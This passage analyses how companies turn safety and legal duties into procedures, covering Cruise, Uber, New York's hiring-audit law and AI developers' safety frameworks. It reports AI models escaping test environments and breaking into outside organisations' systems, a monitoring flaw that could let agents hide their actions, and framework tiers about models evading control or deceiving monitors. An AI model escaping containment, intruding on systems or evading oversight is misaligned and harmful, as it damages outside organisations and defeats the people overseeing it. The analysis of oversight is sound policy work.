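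Cruise responded with changes to both its cars and its organization. It recalled 950 vehicles for a software update that it said would have kept the car still after the collision, and paused all driverless operations. Eleven employees directly or indirectly involved in the briefings left, and the company cut 24% of its workforce. Quinn Emanuel recommended a regulatory team that reports to the chief executive, and that a lawyer and either a senior engineer or chief safety officer approve every accident report. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise accepted Quinn Emanuel's conclusions and promised better processes for dealing with regulators.

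Fortune reported that the Public Utilities Commission could have fined Cruise $1.5 million over the alleged cover-up, and that Cruise offered $75,000. Losing its permit, which stopped its driverless business in California, was probably a much heavier penalty. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, so the new procedures, like Uber's, were never tested for long.

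### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI models had escaped test environments and broken into the systems of outside organisations. Unlike Uber, which had lacked a formal safety plan, both companies already had safety frameworks. The weakness was in how they contained and monitored their models before public release.

OpenAI's stated priorities in August were to secure its research environments, expand monitoring of its models' chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works), and do more alignment research, which aims to make models behave as intended. These priorities suggest where the company thought its protections fell short. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that it had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety.

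A pause sets a company back far more than a statement does, because it delays the next product while competitors keep working. But public embarrassment may not have been the main reason for OpenAI's pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for stronger safeguards. One was the July incident, and the other was early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the highest level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety framework. The evidence about Astra might have led to a pause even if the July incident had never become public.

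The August measures did not prevent another incident in September, when a research model gained limited internet access and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

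On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, announced that they had found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. When OpenAI publicly described its new controls on 23 October, it had been training under them for about three weeks, too short a time to judge whether they will last.

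Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and reassigned about 150 engineers to safety work. The halt prevents another escape during such a test, but it also delays learning what the models can do. The reassignment is a large commitment, but headcount only measures safety activity. The effect on risk depends on what the engineers change and whether they stay on the work after public attention fades.

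OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information, and to include stronger protections against models getting around a developer's own controls. In 2024, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* calls the new request a surprising reversal, but mistakenly says that OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2024. That bill was not introduced until 2025.

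OpenAI's request for rules makes sense if AI companies share a reputation. An escape at one developer could make the public distrust all of them, and a law can require precautions from a developer that would otherwise leave them to the others. Self-interest could also explain the request, as it could Anthropic's support for SB 53. OpenAI was already paying for stronger monitoring and security, and a law could make its competitors do the same. Still, the rules would cover the kind of failure OpenAI had just had, so it could be penalized if its new controls did not work.

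### What reputation misses

Outsiders cannot react to harm they do not know about. Uber created its safety department only after a death that became public. Its test vehicles had already been in 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Most were minor, but in one the operator had to take over to avoid a head-on collision. Arizona's authorities told investigators that they had collected no safety information from self-driving companies.

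Incidents involving AI agents may be harder to notice than car crashes. After July, OpenAI reviewed its models' activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of those organisations might never have discovered the activity, or traced it to OpenAI, on their own.

Public attention may fade before a company has finished changing. Barnett and King found partial evidence against this in the chemical industry, where they saw no sign that concern had worn off as time passed after Bhopal. But they were measuring how investors reacted to new accidents. A company that has no new accident may face little pressure to complete a reform that takes four or five years, as Uber's was meant to. One remedy is to require companies to provide information regularly, whether or not anything has gone wrong. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that the federal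 road safety regulator require safety self-assessments, which had been voluntary, from companies that wanted to test self-driving systems on public roads.

Fear for its reputation can also lead a company to say less. Suppose a company that discloses a failure has a 90% chance of public blame and would lose $100 million if blamed, an expected loss of $90 million. Hiding the failure cuts the chance of blame to 50% but doubles the loss, so the expected loss rises to $100 million and disclosure is cheaper. If only 40% of hidden failures came out, the expected loss from hiding would be $80 million, and hiding would be cheaper. Whatever Cruise intended, its silence about the dragging was likely to increase its losses, because city transport, police and fire officials saw the full video later the same day and could tell other agencies. A company is more likely to keep a failure hidden if the only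 evidence is on its own computers.

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a good deal in 2026. Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organisations. OpenAI notified the organisations its agents had affected and reported a flaw it had found in a widely used data compression tool while testing its own defences. Some of this disclosure was hard to avoid, because Hugging Face, the AI company that OpenAI's agents broke into, had made the attack public before OpenAI identified its agents as the likely cause. Other affected organisations might also have found traces in their own systems.

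Disclosure can also protect a company's reputation. Barnett and King argue that people who already understand a risk learn less from the next accident, and so react less strongly to it. A company that expects more incidents therefore has a selfish reason to be open about the first. But it still chooses what to look for in its own records and how much to publish, so the METR and Redwood review is better evidence about OpenAI's remaining weaknesses than OpenAI's own announcements are.

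## How legal duties become internal procedures

Laws that require companies to protect privacy or avoid discrimination rarely specify how, so someone inside the company has to decide what the duty means for the people who write code, handle data or hire staff. The legal sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers made these decisions under civil rights law. She concluded that employers partly create the law they are supposed to obey, and called this legal endogeneity.

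### How a procedure comes to count as compliance

Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) describes the whole process by which legal duties become internal procedures. The process begins with a law that states a broad principle but leaves its key terms undefined. For instance, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employment discrimination but did not define discrimination or specify what an employer must do to avoid it.

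Personnel managers, lawyers and consultants tell employers what the law means. They have a stake in this advice, because employers value them more when the law seems threatening. In *Professional Construction of Law* (1992), Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger argued that personnel and legal journals had greatly exaggerated the threat of wrongful-dismissal lawsuits.

Employers respond by creating things outsiders can see, such as an equal opportunity office, a written policy, a complaints procedure or a training course. Other employers copy them. Managers also fit the new procedures to their own priorities. For *Internal Dispute Resolution* (1993), Edelman, Erlanger and Lande interviewed people who handled discrimination complaints inside organisations. The handlers often recast complaints as poor management or personality clashes, then tried to restore good working relations and paid less attention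 to whether anyone had broken the law.

In time, people come to see the office and the policy as signs of compliance. An employee who sees them may decide that the company treated her fairly, or that she would lose a lawsuit. If she sues, the company's lawyers point to the policy, and judges may accept it as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether it works. When they do, a procedure that began as a guess about how judges would read the law becomes part of the legal standard.

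That last step goes beyond decoupling, in which a company's practice drifts away from its policy and the company risks exposure if a court looks closely. In Edelman's account, the judge is satisfied by the policy, so the company has little legal reason to close the gap.

### Evidence from employment discrimination law

Edelman's evidence for the early steps comes partly from *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), which used a national survey of 346 organisations to trace how equal opportunity offices and rules spread after the 1964 Act. The survey recorded whether these structures existed, but not how they affected anyone's chances of being hired or promoted.

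*The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger, 1999) traces the later steps for internal grievance procedures. Personnel professionals promoted these procedures as protection against lawsuits, employers adopted them, and courts came to recognise them. In 1998 the US Supreme Court held that an employer could defend itself against some claims of harassment by a supervisor if it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and the employee had unreasonably failed to use its procedures. Reasonable care ought to mean more than having a policy, but Edelman argued that lower courts often treated a policy and a complaints procedure as enough.

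The broadest test is *When Organizations Rule* (2011), in which Edelman, Krieger and colleagues read a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They looked for deference, in which a judge inferred fair treatment from the existence of a procedure without examining whether it was adequate. Deference became more common over the period. It was most likely when the person suing had little power and when the judge had to rule on something nobody could observe directly, such as a manager's intent.

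This is good evidence that judges' reasoning changed, but weaker evidence about discrimination itself. A written opinion is not proof of what happened at work, some of the employers who won may have deserved to, and most disputes end without an opinion. Still, judges relied most on formal procedures when they were least able to check the facts, and few judges could easily check a claim about the safety of an AI model.

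### Privacy officers and privacy engineers

Ari Waldman, a privacy scholar, found much the same process in technology companies. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), he interviewed engineers and other technologists about how they considered privacy when designing products, and lawyers about how they wrote privacy notices. Many of the technologists understood privacy narrowly, as giving users notice or keeping data secure, and barely considered it in their design work.

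In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), Waldman applied Edelman's theory to privacy law. GDPR, the European privacy law, requires companies to build data protection into their systems and, in some cases, to assess the risks before they process data. Both duties could change a product. Waldman described how privacy staff and software vendors had turned privacy law into forms, audit trails and training sessions. The vendors' engineers decide which questions the software includes, so a company that buys it adopts their interpretation of the law, perhaps without noticing that other interpretations were possible.

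Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan had reported much more encouraging findings in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011). The chief privacy officers they interviewed at American companies described their job as meeting customers' expectations rather than just completing legal formalities. Several outside pressures had led them to this view. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, could act against "unfair or deceptive" practices, and nobody could say in advance exactly what that phrase covered. State laws required companies to tell people when their data had leaked, and journalists and campaigners publicised failures.

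Uncertainty about what the law required gave the officers power. Executives can hand a fixed checklist to a junior lawyer, but when nobody knows what the regulator will object to next, they need someone with judgement and have a reason to involve that person while engineers are still designing the product.

Bamberger and Mulligan extended the research to Germany, Spain, France and the United Kingdom in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). All four countries applied the same European directive, yet practice differed, so the directive's wording cannot explain the whole difference. German and American privacy officers had more influence inside their companies, while those in France and Spain focused more on legal formalities.

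The two bodies of research differ in almost everything that could affect the answer:

| | Bamberger and Mulligan | Waldman |
|---|---|---|
| People interviewed | Chief privacy officers, chosen in the US because peers considered them leaders | Engineers, lawyers, privacy staff and vendors' executives |
| Publication | 2011 and 2015, before GDPR took effect | 2018 and 2020, partly after it |
| Signs of serious practice | Officers' authority, resources and role in product decisions | Effect of privacy on designers' daily work |
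| Measured harm to users | No | No |

Both accounts can be right, because a respected privacy officer may influence a company's largest decisions while an engineer three levels down never hears from her. Waldman presented his 2018 findings as parallel to theirs. Leading officers probably also work at unusually careful companies, and they were describing their own achievements. Waldman's interviewees weren't a random sample either, so his work does not establish how common hollow compliance is.

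Practice may also have worsened between the two periods, as a young profession settled into routine and vendors began to sell compliance as a product. Testing this would require interviewing officers and engineers at the same companies repeatedly over several years and checking what data the products collected.

### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and in effect since July 2023, lets outsiders see part of this process and count the results. It covers "automated employment decision tools", which are software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score or rank people for hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

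The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups:

*impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group*

If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and can prompt further investigation. Local Law 144 uses the same calculation but sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and comply fully with the city's law, though it may then face a claim under federal law.

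The employer's main discretion is in deciding whether the law applies. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those of human reviewers. Two employers using identical software could reach opposite answers because one says its recruiters treat the score as just another piece of information. Auditors also have discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules leave the auditor to work out how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

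In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested what a job seeker could find out. They trained 155 students at Cornell University to search the websites and job listings of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each, in October and November 2023. Many of the employers had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The researchers checked the students' findings and also wrote to the employers, which turned up two more audits.

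Researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

These counts do not give a rate of violation. An employer with nothing on its website might not use such a tool, or may have concluded, correctly or not, that its tool falls outside the law. It may have posted the documents somewhere obscure. It may send the notice by email or post, which the law permits, and the students would not have seen it because they did not submit applications. Less innocently, the employer might not know about the law, might be using a tool while it looks for an auditor, or might be withholding a bad audit. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". An outsider cannot tell a violation from a case where no duty exists, because only the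 employer knows how it uses its software.

Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One that used the kind of tool the law regulates elsewhere said it had chosen not to do so for New York jobs. This changed how it hired, though nobody knows whether its recruiters are any fairer than the tools. Another employer in the study had published a bias audit under a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

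Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below that threshold. Several auditors also said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Before the students began looking, one employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Selective publication is a likelier explanation for the published results than an almost complete absence of biased tools, though this evidence doesn't prove that employers hid bad results.

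Hiding a bad result can be cheaper than publishing it. The city's penalty is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. At a 5% chance of paying that maximum, the expected cost is about $27,000. Publishing a low ratio gives evidence to federal regulators and potential plaintiffs. Wright and colleagues argue that such cases can cost far more than the city's penalty, although the one settlement they cite, over age discrimination, was only $365,000.

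### What the state's auditors found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The department had relied mainly on complaints and received very few, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). One reason may be that calls did not get through. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). To complain, a rejected applicant would also need to know that software had played a part in the decision.

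The department had also checked 32 companies itself and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors identified at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. DLA Piper adds that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when it made these decisions. Nobody had tested the auditors' findings in a hearing, but the gap is too large to be explained by differences of opinion. It resembles the end of Edelman's process, except that a regulator rather than a judge saw a document and mostly took it as compliance. The department may have done this more from a lack of expertise than from any settled belief that the documents were enough.

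The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes an agency that has since become more aggressive and gained money and staff, and the firm reports that a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists will help it build cases. The department's record settlement, $131.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash in September 2026, concerned workers' pay. These developments make the threat of enforcement more credible, but they are little indication of whether the department can now recognise an inadequate bias audit.

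### Bringing the EU AI Act to developers

Wright and colleagues could see only what employers published. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, watched developers at a startup decide how to respond to the EU AI Act. The startup makes training and support software for industry and has about ten people in development and related jobs. Jarvers was both a researcher and the startup's AI governance officer. The company's products were not "high-risk" under the Act, the category that carries the heaviest duties for AI systems, but its leaders wanted to prepare in case later products were.

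Before the workshop, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos turned the relevant articles of the Act into 14 requirements on matters such as logging, documentation, risk management and human oversight. Eight employees (three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner) attended the 90-minute workshop in November 2025. They split into three groups, wrote down what they already did about each requirement, and proposed ways to meet it. The groups then jointly placed the proposals on a chart of effort against impact. The researchers and the company's chief technology officer turned the results into a 12-month plan, with individual tasks in the system that developers used for their other work.

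The developers welcomed requirements that helped them build the product. The Act's logging rules, for example, suited them because they wanted to trace errors that customers reported. Two developers installed a logging system in about 32 hours of work, and one engineer said the team could now see exactly what had happened when something went wrong. The system still fell short of the Act in one respect, because it recorded which customer organisation had used the software but not which individual had checked the result.

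Some requirements needed almost no work. The company's chatbot already made clear to users that they were dealing with AI, so the company spent two hours reviewing and documenting this, and did not change the product. This is a plain case of minimum compliance, and it is acceptable if the earlier design was good.

The developers rated technical documentation and formal risk management worst, as high effort and low impact. After spending about eight hours on diagrams of the system's architecture, they judged the benefit beyond compliance "negligible". Legal uncertainty was part of the problem. The European Commission had not published the simplified form that the Act promised to small companies, so the startup did not know how much of its work it would have to redo.

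Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos conclude that developers engage seriously with a requirement when they can see that it helps users or themselves, and treat it as box-ticking when it seems to serve only auditors. That is plausible, but developers' enthusiasm is a poor guide to a requirement's value, because documentation exists partly so that people outside the company can find faults the developers missed.

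The study followed three of the planned actions for eight weeks and measured no safety outcomes. It describes one willing company that already held certificates in security and AI management. Employees answered non-anonymous surveys from a colleague whose job was governance, although an outside researcher helped run the workshop and took her own notes. Even in these friendly conditions, seven of the eight agreed afterwards that governance requirements compete with product quality for time and resources. The workshop led some developers to see the law as useful, but it is unknown whether they still will when a deadline is close.

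### Precise rules and broad duties

Legislators who want to avoid hollow compliance can write a more precise rule or a broader duty. Louis Kaplow, an economist and legal scholar, compared the costs of these approaches in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A precise rule costs more to write because lawmakers must work out its content in advance, while a broad duty costs more to apply because companies, regulators and judges must work it out case by case. Precision is therefore more worthwhile when the same situation comes up often, and less so when the technology changes faster than the rule.

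Precise rules are also easier to game. Suppose a hiring tool passes 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.76. If its vendor adjusts the tool to pass two more women, the ratio reaches 0.8, but the gap is still ten percentage points and nobody has investigated its cause. Illinois now forbids employers to use zip codes as a stand-in for race or other protected traits when they use AI in employment decisions. An investigator can easily check whether an employer uses zip codes, but the employer can replace them with the length of an applicant's commute.

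Illinois combines this with a much broader duty. Since January 2026, using AI in employment decisions has been a civil rights violation there if the effect is discriminatory. This duty applies to the employer with the commute data. But Illinois does not require a bias audit, so applicants may struggle to show a discriminatory effect that is visible only in the employer's own records.

Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, will test Edelman's theory fairly directly. According to National Law Review, an employer will not be able to escape a discrimination claim by blaming its software, but evidence that the employer tested for bias can count when the claim is judged. A judge could ask what the test found and what the employer changed afterwards, or could note only that a test took place, as many judges did with grievance procedures.

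Local Law 144 specifies the audit calculations precisely but defines loosely who must perform them. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any tool that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, whatever weight the employer claims to give it. They would also put every audit in one public collection, in a common format, and they suggest setting a minimum impact ratio even if the number is somewhat arbitrary. A minimum would invite the kind of adjustment in the example above, but it would also make the worst tools unlawful, which the present law does not.

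In Bamberger and Mulligan's account, a broad duty worked well because companies faced a regulator that might act and a public that would hear about failures. New York's department, in its first two years of enforcing Local Law 144, could not reliably assess documents that employers had already published, and it would probably have done worse with a vague duty to be fair. A clear rule about who must publish what suits such a regulator better, because even a student with half an hour could then report a missing audit as a violation.

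## How AI companies write the safety rules they are held to

New York's hiring law lets employers decide whether it applies to them, and California's SB 53 lets a large AI developer write most of the rules it must then follow. California can fine a developer for breaking a promise in its safety framework, but not for promising too little, as long as the framework covers the required topics.

### The cost of a precise promise

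Suppose two companies each release six models in a year, and outside assessors test five of each company's six before release. One company's framework promises an outside test of every model, while the other's promises one "where appropriate". Although both did the same thing, the first company has broken its framework and could pay up to $1 million, while the second probably has not broken its own. The first company could hire more assessors next year, but rewriting the promise is cheaper.

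The fine is small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. But a company that uses the same document to show that it follows the EU code could also draw scrutiny from a regulator that can impose far larger fines.

Vague wording also carries some risk for a company. The Attorney General might argue that an outside test was plainly appropriate for the sixth model, and a court might agree. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI study, points out that it is still legally unclear what counts as a company breaking its own framework. It accepts that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, but argues that frameworks are supposed to hold companies accountable in this way.

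### Separate legal and voluntary documents

A company can reduce the risk without giving up its more ambitious promises by putting them in a separate document. Anthropic did this in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It announced that it would use its new Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulation, and keep its older Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as its "voluntary safety policy". The RSP would describe what Anthropic thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. Stelling and colleagues could have scored either document and chose the RSP because they judged it more comprehensive.

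In the same announcement, Anthropic argued that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their safety practices as models grew more capable or competition increased. The law can do that only for promises in the document it requires. Two months later, Anthropic removed from the RSP its best-known promise, to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. It did so openly and explained why, but SB 53 did not require either, because the RSP was voluntary.

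OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) described its existing Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. A new document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is meant to satisfy "baseline legal requirements". It serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework that the EU code requires.

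The legal document is broader than the voluntary one in some respects. OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal document starts at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, as SB 53 does. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which is not among the risks that the Preparedness Framework tracks or marks for research. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, so for now this commits it to little. Still, OpenAI addressed the risk because the EU code lists manipulation among its main risks, which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not include.

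The voluntary Preparedness Framework also affects what OpenAI does. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI applied the framework in August 2026 when it judged that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. The legal separation between the two documents may also be incomplete, because the Governance Framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a release. A court would have to decide whether violating that appendix also violates the legal framework.

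Stelling and colleagues scored a single framework each for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and they mention a separate legal document only for Anthropic. They finished scoring before February 2026, so any of the first three companies may have written a second document since, as OpenAI did. A company with only one document has a stronger reason to soften it, because every ambitious sentence could become enforceable.

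Two of these companies softened their frameworks while the study was under way. xAI's February 2025 draft included a commitment to have outside teams test its safeguards. By August, xAI had removed that commitment and replaced "would" with "may" in many places. Google DeepMind had promised to update its safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) after further testing, but in the next version it wrote that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". It also replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. Legal caution is one possible motive, although xAI made its changes before SB 53 became law. Either company may also have kept stronger practices than it described.

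### Loss of control in OpenAI's two documents

For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the upper tiers in OpenAI's legal document repeat the thresholds in its voluntary one almost word for word. The documents differ much more on loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI model.

| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary, April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal, May 2026) |
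|---|---|---|
| Definition | No single category. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement, and lists long-range autonomy, self-replication, underperforming in tests and undermining safeguards as research topics | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This includes a model that evades control, or acts on its own in ways that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them |
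| Tiers | High and Critical, for self-improvement only | Three tiers, based on autonomy, deception and unauthorised action. All are "exploratory" except where they concern self-improvement |
| Required action | High: stronger security. Critical: halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No action for any particular tier. OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels |
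| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from a Safety Advisory Group. A board committee can reverse the decision | No named person accepts the risk. The Safety Advisory Group and outside experts inform the decision |
| Changing the text | OpenAI can change it by its own decision. The advisory group can recommend updates | The legal department oversees updates. Two boards see important ones, and OpenAI publishes its reasons within 30 days |

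OpenAI seems to have assembled the legal definition from the rules it has to meet. The part about murder, assault, extortion and theft follows SB 53's list of incidents. The part about directing, modifying or shutting down a model also appears in *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that the evaluation organisation METR built mainly from the EU code. METR's version lists self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals among the possible causes. OpenAI's list leaves these out and mentions self-improvement twice.

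METR says it does not believe its template reduces risks to acceptable levels, and does not think it would recommend the template if no regulation required one. A company could therefore adopt the template, come close to meeting both sets of rules, and still have a framework that METR considers inadequate.

The voluntary document's Critical threshold is fairly measurable. A model reaches it if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it speeds up AI research so much that, for several months, a generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generation, which would take about four weeks at that speed. Several new generations of model might exist before anyone had confirmed the second condition, which OpenAI calls a lagging indicator.

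The legal document's tiers are harder to apply. At Tier 2, a model performs about as well as an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, even when people or software monitor its written reasoning. OpenAI does not explain which tier applies to a model that meets only one of these conditions. At Tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably detect whether the model is evading human control. Such a model could also hide that it had reached Tier 3. OpenAI partly allows for this by treating test results as a lower bound on what a model can do and by promising safety margins, but it does not say how large the margins will be.

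The promise to halt development appears only in the voluntary document. In the legal one, OpenAI says it may approve a model for continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable. This suggests that it would not approve a riskier model, but its explicit promise covers only deployment. The legal document also applies to internal deployment only "in some cases", when the risk is that a model gets around oversight. This gap is considerable because OpenAI's models broke out of test environments in 2026 before any public release.

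OpenAI's practice may since have gone beyond both documents. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. If OpenAI wrote these reviews into its legal framework, California could penalise it for abandoning them.

The legal document has stricter rules for changes than the voluntary policy. OpenAI must publish and justify important changes within 30 days and reassess the whole document every year. OpenAI's lawyers oversee the process, which makes sense for a legal document, but they may favour changes that reduce liability over changes that reduce risk. The voluntary policy contains the tougher promise, but OpenAI can withdraw it more easily.

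### SaferAI's scores for twelve companies

Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised to publish one at the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting in 2024. They based 65 criteria on risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings. Risk identification covers how a company looks for things that could go wrong, and risk analysis covers how much risk it will accept and how it measures that. Risk treatment covers safeguards, and governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

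Each criterion receives a score from 0% (the framework does not mention it) to 100% (it could hardly be better), and firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". On halting development, for example, OpenAI scored 50% because it commits to stop at Critical capability but does not address withdrawing a model it has already released. One of two researchers gave each criterion its initial score, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

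| | Overall | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best existing promise on every criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

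The lowest overall score was 8%, for the Canadian company Cohere. The one-point difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is not meaningful, given how much judgement the scoring involves. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%, but SaferAI had helped it write its framework.

Nine of the 12 companies scored zero on committing to look for kinds of risk they had not already identified, and none scored above 10%. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to tell whether a risk qualified. No company defined its risk tolerance by combining the size of a harm with its probability. The median score was 6% for evidence that measures against loss of control would work. Google DeepMind, like OpenAI, called its thresholds for this risk exploratory, and did not say how much of it would be acceptable.

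Governance had the largest gap between typical and best practice. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail. Companies in other industries have had risk officers and auditors for decades, so AI companies could adopt them without new research. Low scores are easier to excuse for measuring the risk of a model that might deceive its testers, because that science is much less developed.

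The researchers deliberately chose a standard higher than any AI company currently meets, so low scores were likely. The bottom row is a fairer comparison, since it shows what a company would score if it copied the best promise any of the 12 had made on each criterion. It is still flawed, because the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria came from a company outside the five leading developers, and a company with less capable models can promise a lot while expecting never to have to deliver.

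The method measures whether a promise exists, not whether it is a good one or whether the company keeps it. A company could score well for setting a clear threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model. Results also depend on what the assessors read. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind here because it published more detailed threat scenarios and monitoring plans, but AI Lab Watch, a rating project that also considers evidence such as published research and model documentation, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

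A company that replaces "will" with "may" lowers its score from raters like SaferAI but also reduces its legal risk under SB 53. Such ratings therefore encourage firm commitments, though probably less strongly than SB 53 discourages them. The scores are also partly out of date, since Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its RSP, which version 3.0 replaced in February 2026.

### What OpenAI's wording allows

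Another method is to examine what a single framework's wording lets particular people do. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) does this for the April 2025 text, drawing on affordance theory, which studies how objects make some actions easy and others difficult. In the paper's terms, a policy *demands* an action if nobody can get around the requirement and *requests* it if somebody can. A policy can also *encourage*, *discourage*, *refuse* or *allow* an action.

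Coggins and colleagues applied these terms to OpenAI's chief executive, its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. The chief executive appoints the advisory group and can reject its recommendations. He can also act without it, since OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". The board committee may reverse his decisions, but Coggins and colleagues count this as a request because nothing forces the committee to act.

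They also compared the framework with a list of 24 kinds of AI risk compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and found that it requests tests for some risks in three of them but requires no tests. The framework allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm what the competitor has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

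The most useful result is the account of who can overrule whom, because a reader who saw only the list of safeguards could easily miss that the chief executive can set the experts' advice aside. The finding that the framework demands nothing is less informative. Coggins and colleagues base it partly on the framework being only a PDF file, and by that test no written policy could demand anything, including the legal framework, which is also a PDF but which California can fine OpenAI for breaking.

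Some of their other conclusions seem too strong. They write that OpenAI encourages the release of models with "Medium" capability for severe harm, because it removed the Low and Medium levels from the framework. OpenAI explained that those levels had not affected its decisions, so "allows" would be fairer than "encourages". The 24 risks include unfair discrimination and environmental harm, which a document about catastrophes was not meant to cover. The paper also cites a May 2024 announcement to state that the chief executive co-leads the board's safety committee, but he left the committee later that year.

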